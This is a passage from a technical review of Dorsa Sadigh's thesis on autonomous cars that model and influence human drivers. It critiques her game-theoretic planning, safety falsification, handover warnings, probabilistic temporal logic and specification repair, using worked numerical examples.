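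The 41.7% that crashed or left the road is not an error rate for Sadigh's planner, because the models drove on their own for the length of each recording and their mistakes could build up. The planner predicts a few steps, then starts again from the cars' observed positions. The models also planned only a fifth of a second ahead and could accelerate at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can do. Siebinga and colleagues say they can't tell which errors a controller would tolerate. The problem with the closeness feature is harder to dismiss, because it follows from how the feature works and more data would not remove it.

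Two of the same researchers later tested the controller on people. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had participants merge on a simulated highway with either Sadigh's controller or another human driver. They measured perceived safety, workload, merging success and opinions of the other car's driving, and found important differences in drivers' experience that the usual performance measures would miss. They criticise the original phone study for relying mostly on visual inspection of averaged trajectories. That is a little harsh, since Sadigh also tested the robot's estimates statistically, but those tests didn't measure the driver's experience.

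### Drivers who can't foresee the plan

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018), which Sadigh co-wrote, sharply criticizes the leader-follower model for making the driver a "pure follower" who accommodates the robot's plan and never tries to influence it. The model also assumes that the driver knows the plan in advance, which Fisac and colleagues consider realistic only over very short horizons. This is a problem for the thesis, because the longer horizon that Sadigh wants for real roads would make the assumption less plausible.

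Fisac and colleagues demonstrate the problem by extending such a planner's horizon to two seconds. Their simulated robot comes up behind a driver who holds a constant, slow speed. At every step it predicts that the driver will speed up to make way, and it ends up braking abruptly.

Their alternative brings back a simplified version of the game. A strategic planner plans five seconds ahead using a rough model of the cars' motion. At each half-second step, the driver reacts to the robot's current action without knowing the rest of its plan. The strategic planner calculates in advance how good each situation is for the robot, and a detailed half-second planner uses those values to choose where its own plan should end. In simulation, this robot overtook a driver and merged in front, while the short-horizon planner overtook but never merged.

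Fisac and colleagues left the reaction term that Sadigh obtains by implicit differentiation out of their detailed planner. When they put it back, the robot tried to merge before it had passed the other car, and the two collided. In other situations the term made no difference, so they judged it not worth the computation. Their drivers were all simulated, and the collision happened in their combined planner, not in Sadigh's original one. The collision shows that the term can be dangerous when the other driver doesn't make way, but the simulations don't measure how often real drivers would fail to do so.

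The new game also allows for a driver who isn't perfectly rational. The robot overtook when it had high confidence in its driver model and stayed behind when it had low confidence. The computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so the method handles only one human driver.

Sadigh calls Chapter 3's restriction to one driver an even bigger limitation than its simple simulator, because it isn't obvious how to formulate the problem when several people react to each other. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), another paper she co-wrote, avoids this problem by having each autonomous car consider its influence on one driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a graph of who affects whom to choose the few road users worth including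 in the game. In simulated intersections, this led to less needless waiting than considering other road users one pair at a time.

### Learned predictions in place of a reward function

Recent planners keep Sadigh's idea that predictions should depend on the car's own plan, but many replace the hand-built driver model with a neural network trained on traffic data. *Driving is a Game* (2025) starts with an existing network's forecasts, which ignore interaction, then alternately adjusts the car's plan to the other drivers' predicted responses and those responses to the plan. The car and the other drivers therefore influence each other, which partly answers the objection to treating the human driver as a pure follower.

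*INTERACT* (2026) uses the map to generate a small set of distinct intentions for the car and runs the network once for each intention to predict how other drivers would react. It then refines each plan, penalizing changes so large that the predicted reaction would no longer apply. Sadigh's method calculates how the reaction changes with the plan, which *INTERACT* avoids by keeping its changes to the plan small.

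Researchers also still use probing. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) generate several possible reactions to each candidate action, so the car can choose actions that clarify an ambiguous situation. In simulation, this was safer and more efficient than both predicting first and planning afterwards and accounting for interaction without probing. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), even state-of-the-art interactive systems lack an understanding of how other road users react.

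### Influencing people without asking them

Drivers routinely influence each other, for example by nudging into a lane to see who gives way. Sadigh later presented the work in this light, as a way for autonomous cars to "positively influence" other drivers and make encounters safer. But the mathematics doesn't require the influence to be positive. The car maximises its own reward, which includes the driver's interests only if the engineer adds them. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver.

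In some later simulations, the robot car influences other drivers in unfriendly ways. In Fisac and colleagues' overtaking test, it drives up behind the other car to pressure its driver into changing lanes, a strategy they call "tailgating". In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the robot finds out whether a driver wants to go fast, then slows down in front of that driver to force a lane change.

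*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which Dragan co-wrote, warns that cars are becoming more aggressive as their planners draw on game theory. It proposes adding a courtesy term to the robot's reward and finds that the term also helps explain how people drive. This is a sensible remedy for selfish merging, and it fits easily into Sadigh's framework because the robot already has an estimate of the driver's reward.

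Courtesy works less well for probing, because a probe is meant to provoke a reaction. Braking to find out whether the driver behind is looking at a phone is most dangerous when that driver is distracted. The participants in Sadigh's studies had agreed to take part and could not be hurt, whereas drivers on a real road would have no say. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the conference paper behind Chapter 4, the researchers acknowledge that they had not tested whether people would accept being probed. They add that a probe might make a defensive driver more aggressive, which would change the driving style the robot was trying to measure.

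## Checking safety when the model of the driver may be wrong

In Chapter 6 of the thesis, Sadigh works out how far a driver would have to depart from the learned model for the robot's plan to end in a crash. She uses falsification, which means searching for behaviour that makes a controller fail. In this case, she searches over the actions the driver could take while the robot carries out its plan.

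Let $R_H$ be the learned reward function and $R_H^\dagger$ the driver's true one. Sadigh assumes the two differ by less than some number $\delta$ on every trajectory. Within that bound, the true function can take any form, including one that no weighted sum of the five features could match.

The robot therefore has to worry about any action that would be the driver's best choice under some reward function within $\delta$ of the learned one. Nobody could try out all those functions, but Sadigh proves that an action qualifies exactly when its learned reward is less than $2\delta$ below the best. The search becomes

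$$\min_{u_H} R_R(x_0, u_R^*, u_H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_H(x_0, u_R^*, u_H) > R_H^* - 2\delta,$$

where $u_R^*$ is the robot's plan and $R_H^*$ is the highest learned reward the driver could get in response to it.

To prove this, suppose the driver truly prefers action $u$, while the learned model predicts $u^*$. The learned function can underrate $u$ by at most $\delta$ and overrate $u^*$ by at most $\delta$, so the learned reward for $u$ must be less than $2\delta$ below that for $u^*$. Conversely, if an action's learned reward is less than $2\delta$ below that for $u^*$, raising it by just under $\delta$ and lowering every other action's reward by the same amount makes that action the best choice.

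In an invented example, a driver has three possible responses to a merging robot:

| Driver's action | Learned reward | Possible if δ = 0.1? | Possible if δ = 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Hold speed | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Speed up and crash | 0.60 | No | Yes |

With $\delta = 0.1$ the cutoff is 0.80, and with $\delta = 0.25$ it is 0.50. The plan fails for any $\delta$ above 0.20.

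The test is cautious in one respect, because the reward function in the second half of the proof favours one exact sequence of steering and pedal inputs over nearly identical ones, which real drivers are unlikely to do. The test also assumes the robot follows its plan for the whole planning horizon, whereas a real planner would replan after the first step. Some of the crashes it finds might therefore be avoidable, but it can also miss dangers that build up over several rounds of planning.

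### Estimating the error from comparisons

*Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019), the paper version of this chapter, points out that a large enough error in the driver model can usually produce a failure. The threshold at which failures begin is useful only if the engineer also knows how large the error is likely to be.

Sadigh estimates the learned model's error from comparison queries. Suppose the model scores trajectory B higher than trajectory A by 0.3. The model's errors on the two trajectories must then differ by more than 0.3 if the person prefers A, and by less if the person prefers B. Each answer therefore gives a lower or upper bound on the difference in errors, $\chi$.

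To turn the answers into a probability distribution, Sadigh sorts them by that number and finds the probabilities that best fit them. The probability that $\chi$ is below a number can't fall as the number rises, so the method pools neighbouring answers that are out of order. Take five invented answers:

| Known number | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the answer places χ | Above | Below | Above | Below | Below |
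| Estimated probability that χ is below | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third answers are out of order, so they share a probability of one half. Sorting takes most of the computing time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of answers.

The method assumes that people never answer by mistake, although Chapter 5 allows for mistakes. A careless answer counts as an error in the learned model, so it tends to raise the estimate of $\delta$ and make the test stricter. Sadigh also assumes that the errors on the two trajectories are independent, which is doubtful when the trajectories are similar.

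### One pass and one failure

Sadigh tried the search on two plans, both of which were safe if the driver followed the learned model exactly.

| Plan | Closer call, no crash | Crash | Failure threshold | Result at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.15 | 0.11 | Pass |
| Cross an intersection | δ = 0.015 | δ = 0.05 | 0.025 | Fail |

The last column uses the $\delta$ that Sadigh estimated from 100 comparisons. The lane change narrowly passes, but the intersection plan fails even at a quarter of the estimated error.

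The confidence level of the estimate is unclear. Sadigh defines $\varepsilon$ as the tolerated probability that $\chi$ is larger than $2\delta$ in either direction, so the confidence level is $1 - \varepsilon$. But the thesis gives $\delta = 0.1$ "for confidence level of ε = 0.74", and the 2019 paper repeats the wording. Under the thesis's definition, that is a confidence level of only 26%. Sadigh probably meant 74%, which would still allow about one comparison in four to fall outside the bound.

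The theorem requires the bound to hold for every pair of trajectories, so even 74% confidence would not mean a 74% chance that the driver stays within the tested range. The roughly one in four pairs that break the bound may include the dangerous ones. Because of this gap, Sadigh and colleagues claim too much when they say the method provides "statistical verification guarantees" for the learned reward function.

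Any crash the search finds is real within the model, but the search uses a local optimiser and may miss an action that leads to a crash. The lane change passed this test, but that does not prove that it is safe.

In the intersection example, raising $\delta$ only adds to the actions a driver may take, so the robot's worst-case reward should never go up. But Sadigh's plot of that reward has bumps, which she attributes to local optima. Where the reward rises, the optimiser must have missed a worse action that it had already found at a smaller $\delta$.

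The search is still useful for finding bugs. It takes about a quarter of a second on average and works with any planner that produces a sequence of actions, including a neural network. But Sadigh concludes that falsification isn't enough for designing safe controllers and turns to methods that build safety in from the start.

### Warning the driver in time

In Part II of the thesis, Sadigh replaces the reward function with a specification that the controller must satisfy, so the robot cannot trade safety for speed, as it sometimes did in the probing experiments. She writes specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "no two cars ever occupy the same position" becomes "always, the position of car A differs from that of car B".

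Given such a specification, a program can construct a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does, if one exists. Often none does. In Chapter 7's example, car A has to keep car B in sight, but car C can pull in between them and block the view. The chapter's solution is a controller that drives by itself when it can and calls on a human driver when it might fail. Sadigh derives four criteria for it from the US road safety agency's description of cars that drive themselves but need a person available to take over:

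- It decides when to warn the driver from what it has observed so far, without relying on predictions.
- It calls on the driver as little as possible.
- It gives the warning at least $T$ steps before a possible failure, where $T$ is the driver's response time.
- It drives correctly until the warning and for $T-1$ steps afterwards.

The method starts with a graph of all the ways the environment can force a failure. Each node is a situation, and each edge is a move by the environment followed by the controller's response. Some paths end where the controller has no legal move left. Others end in a loop where the controller can never reach a required goal. The method shrinks each loop to a single node.

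The program then looks for a set of edges whose removal cuts every path to failure. Each removed edge becomes an assumption, such as "when car C is behind us, it does not pull in between us and car B next". The program builds a controller that is correct under these assumptions and a monitor that warns the driver as soon as the environment breaks one.

Many sets of edges would work, so each edge has a cost:

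$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{penalty} \times \text{steps to the nearest failure}}{\text{number of moves open to the environment}}.$$

An early handover carries a higher penalty because the person has to drive for longer. A move carries a lower penalty if the environment has many alternatives, because Sadigh assumes that the environment picks among them at random and is therefore less likely to make that move. To leave time for the driver, the program first deletes every node within $T-1$ steps of failure. It then finds the cut through the remaining nodes with the lowest total penalty, a standard problem called minimum cut.

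Suppose a single path leads from the start through situations 1, 2 and 3 to a crash. The environment has three possible moves at each step, and the penalty is 0.1. If the driver needs two steps, the program deletes the crash and situation 3. A cut between the start and situation 1 has a weight of $0.1 \times 4/3 = 0.13$, and a cut between situations 1 and 2 has a weight of $0.1 \times 3/3 = 0.10$. The program chooses the second cut, which has the lower weight, so the warning comes as the car enters situation 2, two steps before the crash. A driver who needs three steps would get the warning one situation earlier.

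Sadigh proves that the resulting controller meets all four criteria, provided that no failure is possible within the first $T$ steps. The proof guarantees a timely warning but places no restrictions on what the driver does after taking over, so safety from then on depends on the driver. A driver looking at a phone may also need longer to react than the 1 to 2.5 seconds Sadigh cites. The car-following test used a response time of only one step, so it demonstrates the construction but doesn't show whether a person could act on the warning in time.

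For continuous motion, Chapter 8 uses counterexample-guided synthesis, which alternates between finding a plan that works against every disturbance found so far and looking for a new disturbance that breaks it. Any plan it returns works against every disturbance the specification allows, but the loop may never end if there are infinitely many possible disturbances.

### Specifications with probabilities

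A robot rarely knows exactly where an obstacle is. Chapter 9 introduces Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic, in which a specification can require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. The robot learns the probabilities from its sensors, so the constraint changes as it gathers data.

Suppose a quantity $\lambda$ is negative when the robot is safe. Sadigh takes $\lambda$ to be a weighted sum of the robot's state variables $x$, with weights that follow a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The requirement that $\lambda$ be negative with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ then becomes

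$$\mu^\top x - \Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)\,\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} x \rVert < 0.$$

The first term is the mean of $\lambda$, the norm is its standard deviation, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 95% confidence, $\Phi^{-1}(0.05) = -1.645$, so the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations must stay below zero.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 1.645 deviations | Probability of safety | Result |
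|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.18 | 97.7% | Pass |
| −1 | 0.7 | +0.15 | 92.3% | Fail |

Both cases have the same best estimate, and the second fails only because of the uncertainty. The second case also fails the opposite requirement, since the robot is far from 95% sure that it is unsafe. A statement and its negation can therefore both fail in this logic.

The constraint is convex, which makes the optimisation problem easy to solve, and it stays convex when a specification combines such conditions with "and" and "always". The operators "or", "eventually" and "until" require yes-or-no variables that can make the problem much harder.

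In one simulation, a quadrotor had to fly beneath a ceiling whose position was unknown. Its first plan went through the ceiling, but it revised the plan as its sensors gathered data and reached its destination safely. In another simulation, uncertainty about the battery made the quadrotor fly lower.

The 95% applies to each moment separately. The quadrotor planned 20 steps ahead. If each step were exactly 95% safe and the errors were independent, it would have a 36% chance of staying safe throughout. Errors about a single ceiling are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance is probably higher, but the specification doesn't set it. The guarantee also depends on the learned distribution being accurate, and beyond the planning horizon the method assumes that any "always" requirement holds.

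### Repairing impossible specifications

Sometimes the specification itself can't be met. Chapter 10 describes a tool that finds which requirements conflict and suggests the smallest change that would make them achievable. The tool translates the specification and the car's motion into a list of constraints. If no plan satisfies them all, an optimiser finds a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied, but could be if any one of them were dropped. The tool traces these back to the original requirements, allows each requirement to be loosened by some amount, and minimises the total loosening.

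After 1.2 seconds of a simulated lane change, the car had no safe plan. The tool suggested raising the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54. In a left turn, the car was waiting in the middle of the intersection for oncoming traffic when the light turned red. Sadigh had ruled out changes to the traffic-light rules, so the tool raised the acceleration limit from 1 to 11.9 and the speed limit to 2.42. With those limits, the car could turn before the oncoming cars arrived. But if the units are metres and seconds, an ordinary car can't accelerate at 11.9.

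The designer can prevent such repairs by marking a limit as fixed. Otherwise, the smallest numerical change may be the wrong one for safety. In another example, two cars had to stay out of a box around an intersection at the same time. The tool could shrink the box by a total of 0.33 or reduce the robot's minimum acceleration by 0.82. Shrinking the box was the smaller change, but Sadigh chose to slow the car down, which kept the whole safety margin.

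A repair can also avoid a requirement altogether. In a simulated race, the robot had to reach a speed of 0.5 if the other car started at 0.5 or more. The other car started at 0.55. When Sadigh set the tool to prefer changing assumptions, it raised the threshold for the other car's starting speed to 0.56, so the requirement no longer applied. Sadigh writes in Chapter 10 that the choice of repairs rules out "vacuous" changes, but this one looks vacuous.

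In a harder version of the race, the other car could accelerate at up to 2. The tool made the specification achievable by assuming a maximum of 1.24, but the other driver could still accelerate harder than that. Sadigh proves that the tool finds a minimal repair when one exists among the changes it is allowed to make. The designer must decide whether the repaired specification is still worth satisfying.

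In a talk in December 2017, Sadigh presented diagnosis and repair as a way to transfer control to a person when no controller can satisfy the specification. Transferring control makes sense if the person can see something the sensors can't detect. If the conflict comes from the car's physical limits, the person faces the same limits and can only choose which requirement to break.

### Assumptions that a car can check

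All these proofs are about a mathematical model of the road. The thesis's closing chapter discusses how hard it is to make that model realistic. Much of the chapter comes from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), first released as a white paper and revised the following year. The paper explains that verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a specification, and that all three are hard to get when a system uses machine learning.

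For a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to list everything about the environment that matters. Engineers often deal with uncertainty by modelling an environment that can do more than the real one. In traffic, that would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. A learned model of drivers is less pessimistic, but it can be wrong in the cases that matter most. Sadigh writes in the closing chapter that people's actions in extreme events such as car accidents can't be explained as maximising a rational reward. A small $\delta$ would not cover a driver who panics or falls asleep.

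Specifications are also difficult to write, because nobody knows how to state in logic what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object, which is much easier to write down. However, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will also miscalculate the distance, so the proof still depends on the perception component, which nobody could specify.

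Seshia and colleagues' most practical proposal is to have the car identify the assumptions its safety depends on and check them as it drives. The warnings in Chapter 7 already work this way, and Seshia and colleagues say early work has shown that this is feasible in simple cases. They kept developing the programme. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021) lists the principles from a 2020 version, which explicitly calls for probabilistic models of the environment and for safety assurance while the system runs. In *Toward Verified AI* (2022), a video from *Communications of the ACM*, Seshia discusses the version the magazine published that July.

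A car could also check the assumption that its learned model of the driver is right. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a later Berkeley thesis, introduces a monitor that estimates, during an encounter, whether the person's behavior fits the robot's model. The robot then adapts its plans to how far it can trust the model. Chapter 6 of Sadigh's thesis instead fixes $\delta$ in advance, so a car that relied on it would keep the same safety margin even after the driver's behavior stopped fitting the model.
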